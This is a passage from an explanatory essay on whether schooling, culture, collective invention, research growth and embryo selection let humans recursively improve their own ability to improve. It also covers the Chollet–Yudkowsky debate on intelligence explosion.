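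Schooling therefore raises test scores, but perhaps not general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor. Most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined reported individual tests, so those studies could not show whether schooling had raised the general factor or a set of separate skills. Schooling raised scores on fluid tests, such as reasoning and memory, as well as on tests of knowledge. But in the birthday studies the gain was larger on school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8).

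Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) tested this question directly in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?*, using the scores of Scottish people who had taken tests at ages 11 and 70. The data best fit the idea that education improved particular skills without raising general cognitive ability. One group cannot settle the question, but the result agrees with the narrow gains from other kinds of practice.

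### Do the gains from schooling compound?

If each year of school made pupils better learners, those who were already ahead should gain more from the next year. Education researchers call this a Matthew effect. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence, but neither lessens nor widens the impacts*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) looked for something similar in 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. Schooling improved working memory and both fluid and crystallized intelligence, but children from richer families or with more of the genetic variants associated with high scores did not benefit more. This is only indirect evidence about compounding, because a head start from genes or money may not work like one from earlier schooling.

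The long-term results are also hard to reconcile with strong compounding. In the studies that matched people by early scores, the estimated benefit of an extra year fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. In the studies of legal changes, it did not clearly rise or fall with age. If schooling made people learn faster for the rest of their lives, we might expect the gap between those with more and less of it to widen. Some compounding could still go unnoticed, because intelligence tests are a poor measure of what adults learn in their jobs.

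Intelligence and schooling seem to raise each other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* estimated both effects with Mendelian randomization, which uses the chance inheritance of genetic variants somewhat like random assignment in an experiment. One standard deviation more schooling (3.6 years) raised intelligence by 0.57 standard deviations, and the effect of intelligence on schooling was about as large.

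These figures give a rough estimate of feedback strength. If both effects are 0.57, a gain in intelligence leads to more schooling, which then raises intelligence by 0.57 × 0.57, or about 0.32, of the original gain. With r = 0.32, repeated rounds would multiply the first gain by 1/(1 − 0.32), or about 1.5. Improvement would sustain itself only if r reached 1. The estimate of r may also be too high, because genetic variants linked to schooling could affect intelligence in other ways. Most people also finish their education only once, so the loop has little time to repeat.

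### The Flynn effect

Average scores on intelligence tests rose throughout much of the twentieth century. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. According to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, two large reviews found a rise of about three IQ points a decade. At that rate, scores rise 30 points in a century, so an average person from the start would score about 70 by the standards of the end. Psychologists associate such a score with intellectual disability, which does not plausibly describe the average adult in 1900.

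The pattern of gains also suggests a narrower change than a general improvement in the brain. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) notes that abstract reasoning and vocabulary have improved while rote calculation and visual-spatial abilities have declined. Someone who has spent years sorting things into categories at school will find many test questions more familiar than her great-grandmother would have. She may also be better at that kind of reasoning without being better at learning in general.

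Researchers have proposed many causes, including longer education, smaller families, better nutrition, less lead in the blood and more familiarity with tests. Schooling could plausibly explain part of the 30-point rise in test scores. If people stayed in school five years longer and gained two points for each extra year, schooling would account for 10 points. Better nutrition or less lead might do more for brain development, but these improvements would come from outside the mind, since scoring higher on a test does not lower a person's lead levels.

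One finding does look a little like faster learning. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* (2025) reports that the Flynn effect appears mainly as a difference between families, and that children in later families scored higher and also improved faster as they grew up. We would expect faster improvement if a new generation had become better at learning. But the test measures school achievement, so better teaching or more help at home could have produced the same result.

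The rise has since reversed in some places. One review found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012, and a later synthesis found declines in 13 countries across four continents. The causes are uncertain, and the proposed explanations involve many of the same factors as those for the rise. A self-reinforcing process might level off near a ceiling, but a ceiling alone would not make scores fall. The decline is easier to explain if the earlier gains depended on conditions that later changed, or if the tests stopped matching the skills people practise.

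### Is the machinery itself cultural?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) makes a bolder claim than these measurements require. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, she argues that people learn from others how to imitate, understand minds and use language, as well as what to think. She calls the resulting mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Literacy is her clearest example, because everybody agrees that people learn it and that it produces specialised processing in the brain. She extends this account to abilities that many psychologists regard as partly innate.

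In a lecture, *Cognitive Gadgets, the cultural evolution of thinking*, Heyes credits genetic evolution with making humans friendlier than their ancestors, more attentive to one another and better at general learning. In her account, people then use these general abilities to build specialised ones from information they get from others. The Nicaraguan evidence fits this account, because adults who had lived among others for years still needed a richer language to pass a test of understanding beliefs.

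Her critics reply that the theory is premature and that she treats learning and inheritance too much as alternatives. An ability may need both a genetic predisposition and the right experience, so people's failure without the experience does not rule out the predisposition. The Nicaraguan signers could have inherited a capacity to reason about beliefs but needed language to develop it.

The two sides also disagree about what twin studies show. If identical twins are not much more alike than fraternal twins in understanding minds, genes explain little of why some people are better at it than others, but the ability itself could still depend heavily on genes. For example, genes give nearly everyone ten fingers, while accidents cause many of the differences in how many fingers adults have. Another objection is that natural selection could favour genes that make a useful gadget easier to learn,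 so an ability that began as cultural might gradually become partly innate.

Heyes's account is well supported for literacy but still disputed for imitation and language. Even if the whole account is right, the gadgets would change a mind's architecture only in a limited sense. They may be hard to remove once a child has acquired them, but the general learning mechanisms that build them stay the same.

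Her theory would still allow an unusually direct form of recursion. A child who learned to imitate would become better at learning from other people, and could then pick up more ways of learning from them. To test this, researchers would need to show that children who acquire one gadget earlier also acquire the next one faster, and that better teachers do not fully explain the advantage.

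## Groups that improve how they improve

Few people improve the notation or language they learned as children, but both have improved a great deal over the centuries because now and then somebody found a better way and others copied it. A group can improve how it improves even if most of its members never do so alone. For example, people invented writing, printing and universities, which helped later inventors get more done. This process has had thousands of years to repeat, so its record is far longer than that of any single mind.

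### Engelbart's three activities

The engineer Douglas Engelbart, best known for the computer mouse, wanted groups to deliberately improve how they improve. *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (Engelbart, 1992) divides what an organisation does into three activities. Activity A is its ordinary work, such as treating patients in a hospital. Activity B improves that work, for example by finding a quicker way to schedule scans. Activity C improves B. The hospital might record how every past change turned out, so that the people who redesign its schedules stop repeating old mistakes.

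Suppose the hospital treats 100 patients a day. A one-off purchase might permanently raise that to 110. A team that increases the number by five every year would bring it from 100 to 150 after ten years. If a C activity also improves the team, so that it adds five in the first year, six in the second and so on, the hospital would reach 195 after ten years.

Engelbart described investment in B and C as raising the first and second derivatives of the improvement curve, or as "single and double compounding". The second phrase overstates the effect in the example, where the yearly gain goes up by one patient however good the hospital has become, so nothing compounds. Compounding requires the results to go back into the activity that produced them, which Engelbart called bootstrapping. He looked for improvements that all three activities could use, and settled on the way a group records, shares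 and applies what it knows. A better system for searching old discussions would help the staff who treat patients, the staff who redesign the schedules and the programmers who are writing the system's replacement.

In a later talk, *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) argued that the returns on B eventually fall off, which is a reason to invest in C. His example of a good C investment was the relatively small sum that the US Department of Defense spent on what became the internet. But one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of the usual return. Ordinary experience does not help much either, because C is weak and haphazard in most organisations, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute.

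Hanson once suggested that Engelbart, who built tools for making better tools, had been a good candidate for outgrowing everyone else. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Engelbart* that too little of each gain went into producing further gains. Engelbart might have expected cutting and pasting to make a writer 20 per cent more productive. But a word processor doesn't help with the hidden mental processes that produce sentences and arguments, so if he overestimated tenfold how much of her effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real improvement was 2 per cent. The same processes produce ideas for better computers, so hardly any of the gain reaches the next round. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, a 50 per cent boost leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, so the feedback strength is 0.2 in one round and 0.1 in the next.

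Yudkowsky also pointed out that any one group gets most of its progress from outside. If a company creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own research improves its overall progress by half a per cent.

All these numbers are suppositions, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper. His objection about outside progress applies to a company that hopes to outpace the world, but not to humanity, which creates all the progress it uses. A gain that spreads beyond one laboratory can still help humanity improve further. Yudkowsky himself says that the computer mouse did take over the world, as part of a broad, slow cascade. His objection about hidden mental work applies to both the company and humanity, since no tool has yet done that work for people in general.

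### How culture accumulates

For most of history, techniques improved without anyone managing a C activity. Cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and techniques over generations beyond what one person could invent alone, depends first on keeping what earlier people found. A newcomer can learn to make a basket by imitating a weaver, by working out her own method from a finished basket, or by having a teacher correct her. *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which chains of people passed on the skill of making simple flint tools. Chains with teaching, especially spoken teaching, acquired more skill than chains that relied on reverse engineering.

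Copying alone adds errors without improving techniques. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which each person in a chain resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's version. The chains drifted apart about as much as expected if people cannot see size differences below roughly 3 per cent. For techniques to improve, people have to copy whoever is doing best. Techniques improve further when people combine separate inventions, such as a stone blade and a wooden handle.

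Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen set up miniature societies of four people and kept replacing members with newcomers. Participants had to fold a paper plane that would fly far or build a high tower from spaghetti and modelling clay. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that results improved over successive attempts, even though a different person made each attempt and everyone had the same amount of time. However, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* notes that most people have folded a paper plane before, so later participants did not learn everything they knew from earlier ones.

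Larger groups offer more ideas to choose from, but experiments have had mixed results on whether this helps them improve. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, newcomers learned complex tasks such as knot tying. Chains in which five newcomers could watch five predecessors made much more progress than chains in which one newcomer watched one. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, the task was paper planes again, and people saw the work of one, two or four predecessors. The larger groups provided better planes to copy, yet flight distance improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's plane. Even then, it improved by about as much as it did for people who worked alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that seeing several planes had overloaded people's working memory and made them worse at picking the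 best one. If so, working memory is an architectural limit in each member that restricts how much a group can gain from its own variety.

How a group is connected matters as well as its size. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people make virtual objects in a computer game in which some of the other players were learning bots. Groups produced more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large, partially connected and able to learn from one another easily. Partial connection presumably helps because people who see everyone's work soon all copy the same leader, so nobody explores other approaches that might have combined well with the leader's.

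These comparisons give a group much more total thinking time than a lone individual, which critics have called unfair. A chain of four people who work for 25 minutes each has 100 minutes in all. Derex and colleagues designed a study of 570 people to address this objection. Participants made virtual totem poles, which required tools such as axes, which required simpler tools. Some people worked alone for 50 minutes, and others worked alone for 25 minutes on each of four days. The rest formed 53 chains of four people, 53 pairs, or 38 groups of four, and each person had one 25-minute session. As in earlier experiments, scores rose along the chains and with the size of the group.

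Derex and colleagues doubt that equal total time makes the comparison fair either. One person who works for 100 minutes gets quicker with practice and remembers her own failures, but she may also get bored. Members of a group waste time inventing the same thing twice. Newcomers to a chain inherit only recipes and must remake every tool before using it. If remaking a tool took a minute, someone who inherited 20 recipes would have five minutes left for inventing, and someone who inherited 25 would have none. Real societies have a similar problem, since every generation has to learn the old knowledge before adding to it, although better teaching and notation speed up this learning.

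None of these experiments was designed to measure whether a group gets better at improving. If every member of a chain adds two centimetres to the tower, the tower grows steadily, but the feedback strength is zero because the tenth member adds no more than the first. The totem task comes closer to a loop, since an axe makes new discoveries possible, but it doesn't make anyone better at guessing which combinations will work. A technique can also improve along a chain without anyone becoming a better inventor. Derex and colleagues note that this can happen even when nobody understands why the technique works, provided that people copy the successful versions.

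Selective copying does not require human minds. Researchers flew homing pigeons in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. The pairs' routes home became more direct over the generations. Derex and colleagues count this as some form of cumulative culture, but no pigeon has used a better route to improve how it finds routes.

### Population and toolkits

Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared small-scale societies of different sizes. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* gives several reasons why larger ones might have more tools. A larger society has more potential inventors, a skill is less likely to die out when many people have it, and groups in contact can combine what they know.

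The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing tool on ten Pacific islands or island groups around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people as Malekula and five and a half times as many types, or roughly 24 per cent more types for each doubling of population. Larger populations did not always have more types. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 types, while Tikopia had 1,500 people and 22.

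*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones, and the relationship held in a multiple regression. The evidence is weaker among hunter-gatherers, and several analyses have found no relationship.

The most famous case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago. In 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that the Tasmanians lost complex technologies because too few skilled people remained for others to learn from. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a later review of the archaeology that contradicts this. The Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but they then made more complex things, including canoes, clothes and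 stone tools.

The causation could also run the other way. Better nets and ploughs feed more people, so a good toolkit may have produced the large population. This makes it harder to prove that population size drives invention. But if the effect runs in both directions, it creates a second loop, in which knowledge helps feed more people, who then add to that knowledge.

### A growth equation for knowledge

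Economists describe the growth of knowledge with the equation

dA/dt = θLA^φ,

where A is the stock of useful knowledge, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, old discoveries make new ones easier, as calculus did for physics. If it is negative, early researchers have taken the easy discoveries and left the hard ones. At zero, the two effects cancel out. With L fixed, this is the same equation as the one for a self-improving mind, with φ in place of p.

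In the table, A starts at 1 and θL is 0.02, so knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year at first. The number of researchers stays constant.

| φ | A after 50 years | A after 100 years | A after 200 years | Yearly growth at year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | infinite | – | – |

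At φ = 0.5, every discovery helps with the next, but the growth rate of knowledge still halves over a century if the number of researchers stays fixed. Keeping the growth rate constant would take more and more researchers. If their number grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of knowledge settles at n/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 and 1 per cent more researchers every year, that rate is 2 per cent a year for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

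Steady exponential growth therefore has two possible explanations. Either φ equals 1 and knowledge sustains its own growth, or φ is lower and a growing number of researchers compensates. Both produce the same curve, so distinguishing them requires counting the researchers.

Doubling L might also increase the rate of discovery by less than a factor of two, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The totem-makers who invented the same tool twice had this problem on a small scale.

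### Kremer's long acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that over most of history the two loops ran together. For thousands of years, better technology mainly produced more people. When farmers grew more food, more of their children survived, until there were again only just enough resources to go round. L was then roughly proportional to A. Putting A in place of L in the growth equation gives

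dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ),

so growth is faster than exponential whenever φ is above 0. In the simplest version of Kremer's model φ is 1, and doubling the population also doubles the rate at which it grows.

The estimates he used broadly fit this. World population was about 7 million in 4000 BC and took about 1,000 years to double. It was about 1.6 billion in 1900 and nearly doubled in the next 60 years. The fit is poor in places. For example, the population grew from 170 million to 360 million between AD 1 and 1200, a slower doubling than the one before it.

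Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. Kremer's model predicts this order, but with only five cases, the order could have other causes, such as differences in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

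His argument also relies on population figures for the distant past that are largely guesswork. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel argued that they are too unreliable to distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. This matters because separate jumps could have had one-off causes, rather than coming from a feedback loop that should continue unless something interrupts it.

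The feedback loop between knowledge and population did break. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. As people became richer and better educated, they had fewer children, so new knowledge no longer led to more people. The number of researchers could still rise because countries sent a larger share of their people to university and then into laboratories, but that share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

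### More researchers for the same progress

In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort by estimating the number of researchers, dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. If φ were 1, research productivity would stay constant.

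Computer chips are a well-known case of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity in chips fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

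These figures give rough values of φ. In the growth equation, research productivity is proportional to A^(φ−1), so it falls at (1 − φ) times the rate at which A grows. For chips, (1 − φ) × 35 = 6.8, so φ is about 0.8, and better chips evidently helped engineers design the next ones. But much of the growth came from adding researchers. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 under the equation's assumptions, instead of more than three-millionfold.

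The same method gives a φ of about −2 for the whole economy, which would mean that past discoveries make new ones much harder. This estimate is less reliable because it measures knowledge by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain. Alexey Guzey and colleagues objected in 2021 that total factor productivity reflects many things besides ideas and should not be used as a measure of innovation. This is a strong objection to the economy-wide estimate, but it does not apply to the chip estimate, which is based on transistor counts.

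Teresa Fort and colleagues raised a different challenge in 2025. They tracked American firms' patents over 46 years and found that each researcher was producing more patents than before, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality ones. Growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. The economy may therefore have grown slowly for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. But patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, because companies can file more of them without discovering more.

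People interested in AI systems that do AI research have also recently studied the mathematics. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards a vertical line, like that in the last row of the table, is harder to achieve than economic models had suggested. It also describes neglected kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never become infinite at a definite date, such as dA/dt = kA ln A, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The paper particularly emphasises generation time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. In Kremer's loop, a trip included raising a child, so extra food in one year could not produce extra inventors the next, however steep the formula.

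### Has civilisation been doing this all along?

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the self-improvement of groups to argue against an intelligence explosion, writing that "the recursive loop has been in action for a long time". He thought human ability resides mostly in books, tools and institutions, so a smart person raised in the jungle would be only a "hairless ape". Since this larger system had been improving itself for millennia without exploding, he did not expect better brains to change its course. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

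Chollet claimed that the loop has produced only linear progress. He said physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although it had far more physicists. To explain why, an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), described an imaginary field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and difficulty between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and each chooses the most valuable set of remaining discoveries she can make with that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

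Chollet called this an exponential decline, but an exponential would fall by the same proportion each time. Here the second researcher achieves 39 per cent of what the first did, and the third 79 per cent of what the second did. The simulation also leaves out feedback, since no discovery makes another easier. It illustrates how a field gets harder, and Chollet acknowledged that he had no data behind it.

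His wider argument does not depend on the simulation. Suppose each new unit of understanding takes twice as much effort as the last, and society's total effort doubles every 20 years. Understanding then grows linearly, by one unit every 20 years. If effort grew faster, the line would be steeper, and if effort stayed constant, progress would slow. Chollet applied the same reasoning to an AI that rewrites itself, and predicted that it would stagnate unless its computing power kept growing.

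Yudkowsky replied that world economic output refutes the claim that such systems progress only linearly. Output has grown exponentially for a long time, and people have repeatedly found ways around shortages of inputs. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified mind to have the same problem.

Part of this disagreement is about the choice of scale, as it is with measures of intelligence. Economic output can grow exponentially while progress in physicists' understanding of the world seems linear to a scientist. Exponential growth in output also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because adding people and machines raises output too. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show exponential growth from a loop with φ below 1, helped by a growing number of researchers.

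Those figures also count against another of Chollet's claims, that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. His own account of linear progress depends on an explosion in the resources that society gives to science, and trained people are a large share of those resources. A field that needs 18 times as much skilled work to keep its pace is limited by how much thinking people can do. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress would speed up perhaps 50-fold. No evidence supports that figure, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

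Yudkowsky's better argument was that groups combine their members' brains badly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the result to the slowness of speech, which is almost the only connection between one brain and another. Chess may exaggerate the problem, since a team has to agree on a single move, while scientists can divide up a question and work on the parts separately. Still, L in the growth equation is the number of people, and a thousand people do much less than a single mind with a thousand times the capacity of one person might.

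Yudkowsky also disputed how much a mind needs its culture. Human go players learn from a tradition of recorded games and older masters, and he doubted that anyone could reinvent that tradition alone and beat a professional. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the entire tradition in three days by playing against itself. But go has exact rules, so a program can generate all the experience it needs, while a mind learning medicine would have to wait to see whether patients recover.

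Chollet is right that civilisation has long improved its own ability to improve, and that the returns diminish, at least in fields where anyone has measured them. His conclusion that better brains would make no difference is less well supported, because brains hardly changed over those millennia. As Yudkowsky pointed out, chimpanzees are also part of a larger system, yet humans became much more capable than chimpanzees.

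### Whether the group's loop counts

Societies improve themselves recursively. Writing and mathematics help people make later improvements, and they carry over from one problem to the next. This cycle has also repeated many times, more clearly in societies than in any one person.

It is harder to say that the minds in the society improve themselves. A physicist today can solve problems that Newton could not, mostly because she inherited better methods. She spent about 20 years learning them, and her children will have to learn them from scratch. The improvements accumulate as knowledge spread across many people and books. If a society lost its books and schools, it would lose much of its extra ability within a generation or two.

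The loop is still biological, since for nearly all of history every step in it passed through somebody's brain. Those brains determine how fast people absorb old knowledge and limit how much of it one person can combine. In chips, one of the fastest-moving technologies on record, φ is about 0.8, so the loop could speed up or even hold its pace only while the number of minds in it kept growing.

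## Changing the biology on purpose

Human brains have hardly changed as people built civilisation. If people could improve their own brains, and the improved people then found better ways of doing it, the loop of self-improvement would extend to the brain's architecture. The method that has gone furthest in practice lets parents choose among embryos, so it does nothing for anyone already alive.

### Choosing the highest-scoring embryo

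In vitro fertilisation (IVF) clinics fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Before transfer, a laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few of its cells and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the genes and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults.

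Parents who pick the embryo with the highest score, rather than one at random, can expect an average gain of

gain = m × s.

Here m is the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the average, and s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. For five embryos m is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. Only about half of the variation in a score lies within families, so

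s = 15 × √(R²/2),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score explains.

*Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a genetic score that explained 4.3 per cent of the differences in IQ among a group of young Greek men. That makes s about 2.2 points, so the formula gives a gain of 2.6 points from choosing among five embryos and 3.4 from ten. The paper also simulated embryos from real people's genomes and found similar gains of about 2.5 and 3 points.

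Adding embryos soon brings little extra gain. For 1,000 embryos m is 3.24, so choosing from 1,000 would only about double the gain from choosing from ten. Improving the score helps more, since a score that explains four times as much of the variation doubles the gain.

Five years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had published much higher figures in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed an s of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from ten embryos. The arithmetic is the same, but an s of 7.5 requires a score that explains half the variation in IQ, and no such score existed in 2014 or exists now.

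The newest commercial claims fall between the two. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the American company Nucleus Genomics advertised 14 IQ points in September 2026, which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who did not use the test would get an average embryo, so the expected gain is half that, or 7 points. Nucleus puts its score's R² at about 19 per cent among siblings, and with that value the formula gives almost exactly the gains in the company's white paper.

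| Source of the estimate | s, in IQ points | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, score available in 2019 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Nucleus, company claim in 2026 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, assumed future score | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The company's figure is plausible as an average. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* independently calculates a gain of 6 points from ten embryos. It also reports that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. A family could therefore never tell whether the choice had worked, though a 6-point difference across thousands of children would be easy to detect.

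Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that some apparent genetic effects arise because people with similar genes also tend to share social circumstances. Nucleus partly addresses this common criticism by testing its score on about 40,000 siblings. Siblings grow up in the same home, so differences between them are less open to this error. But those siblings all had European ancestry, and scores predict less well for people of other ancestries. The 19 per cent also includes an upward adjustment for the unreliability of a short reasoning test.

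An average gain is a poor guide to how any particular child will turn out. Karavani and colleagues looked at large families whose children had grown up, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. That score predicted height better than any score published at the time predicted IQ. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal.

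The formula also assumes that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Often the embryo doesn't survive freezing or doesn't implant, and the parents use their second or third choice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by gwern, modelled these losses in two groups of IVF patients. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, which could in theory add about 3 IQ points when choosing from ten embryos, the realistic gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

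Nobody has yet measured the effect of embryo screening on an adult. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, the oldest children from screened embryos were just over five in 2025, and there were perhaps a few hundred such children worldwide. A full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection cost between $50,000 and $200,000. Companies in the United States openly sell predictions of intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one, Herasight, that screens for height, longevity and IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all.

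### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom also discussed iterated embryo selection, a way to get far more out of the same scores. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs, and combine these to make new embryos. It would then repeat the cycle, with no child born until the last one. They thought the sperm and eggs might mature in six months or less, so ten cycles could take about five years.

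At 7 points a cycle, ten cycles would add 70 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on and the embryos become more closely related with every cycle. Avoiding inbreeding would take many donors or a lot of work to remove harmful genes. The scores are also based on people within the ordinary range, and variants that each add a point there might not keep adding up at levels far beyond it, which no one has ever reached.

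The plan remains hypothetical because nobody can yet reliably turn human stem cells into working eggs. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan produced mouse pups from eggs grown entirely in a dish, although few of the embryos survived. An American startup, Conception, is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such an egg. Helping an infertile couple have an ordinary child would take only one generation, but iterated selection needs the process to work many times in a row without damage building up. Gwern points out that human cloning also once seemed imminent and, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

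Even if iterated selection worked, it would not be recursive in itself. Every cycle uses the same score and the same laboratory methods, so ten cycles in a dish would not improve the selection process. It would become recursive only if one of the resulting children grew up and improved that process.

### Thirty years a round

A child from a selected embryo might finish a doctorate at 27 and make a useful advance in genetics by 30. Some people would be quicker, but testing the new method and persuading parents to use it would also take time, so 30 years is a reasonable estimate for one round of improvement.

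Suppose the first generation gains 7 points and the feedback strength r is 2, so that each generation's discoveries double the next gain. No study of people has found feedback anywhere near this strong. The second generation would gain 14 more points and the third 28 more, putting the third 49 points ahead of the starting population. Its members would not be ready to do research until 90 years after the first embryos were chosen. The gains would double every 30 years, whereas the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. For the first 30 years, the loop would contribute nothing, whatever the value of r.

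Simple selection could not keep up this pace anyway. If a perfect score captured all the genetic influence on IQ, and genes accounted for 80 per cent of the differences between people, s would be 9.5 points and choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 14.6 points. Better scores could therefore at most roughly double the gain Nucleus already claims. Parents could select again in every generation and add several points each time, as livestock breeders do, but those gains would accumulate without anybody getting better at selecting.

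Meanwhile, the method improves without help from the children it produces. The predicted gain from five embryos roughly doubled between 2019 and 2026 because researchers, none of whom had been selected as embryos, ran larger studies and used better statistics. By the time the first selected children enter the field, others will have been changing it for three decades, so their own contribution will be hard to pick out. *Biointelligence Explosion*, an essay in favor of people redesigning their own genes, predicts that the gains will take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". At 30 years a round, a thousand years would allow only about 33 rounds.

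### Editing an adult's genes

If a treatment could improve the brain of a working geneticist, the next round of improvement could begin within a few years. In 2023, two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong, GeneSmith and kman, proposed sending gene-editing molecules into adult brains to change many of the variants associated with lower intelligence.

Doctors have edited genes inside living people, mostly in the liver and usually one gene at a time. The clearest success in the brain came from adding a gene rather than editing one. Children with AADC deficiency, a rare inherited disease, lack an enzyme that nerve cells need to make dopamine, and many cannot hold up their heads. Surgeons inject a virus carrying a working copy of the gene into the brain, and some treated children have learned to sit or walk. The benefit is so large because a single missing enzyme caused most of their symptoms.

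A healthy adult has no comparable fault to repair. Thousands of genetic variants each make a tiny difference to intelligence, and researchers often cannot tell which variant has the effect and which is usually just inherited with it. Suppose a correct edit were worth 0.2 IQ points and half the edits hit the wrong variant. A gain of 10 points would then take 100 edits in each of a very large number of nerve cells, and every edit would risk damage. Many of these genes may also act while the brain is forming, in which case changing them at 40 would achieve little. No one is known to have become more intelligent this way.

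Some of these problems would be easier to solve in an embryo, where an edit at the one-cell stage can reach the whole body, but that would bring back the 30-year wait. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". He may have a commercial reason to say so, because Herasight sells embryo tests as an alternative to editing. But gwern, who doesn't sell such tests, also lists the small effect of each edit and the difficulty of making more than a few as major limits.

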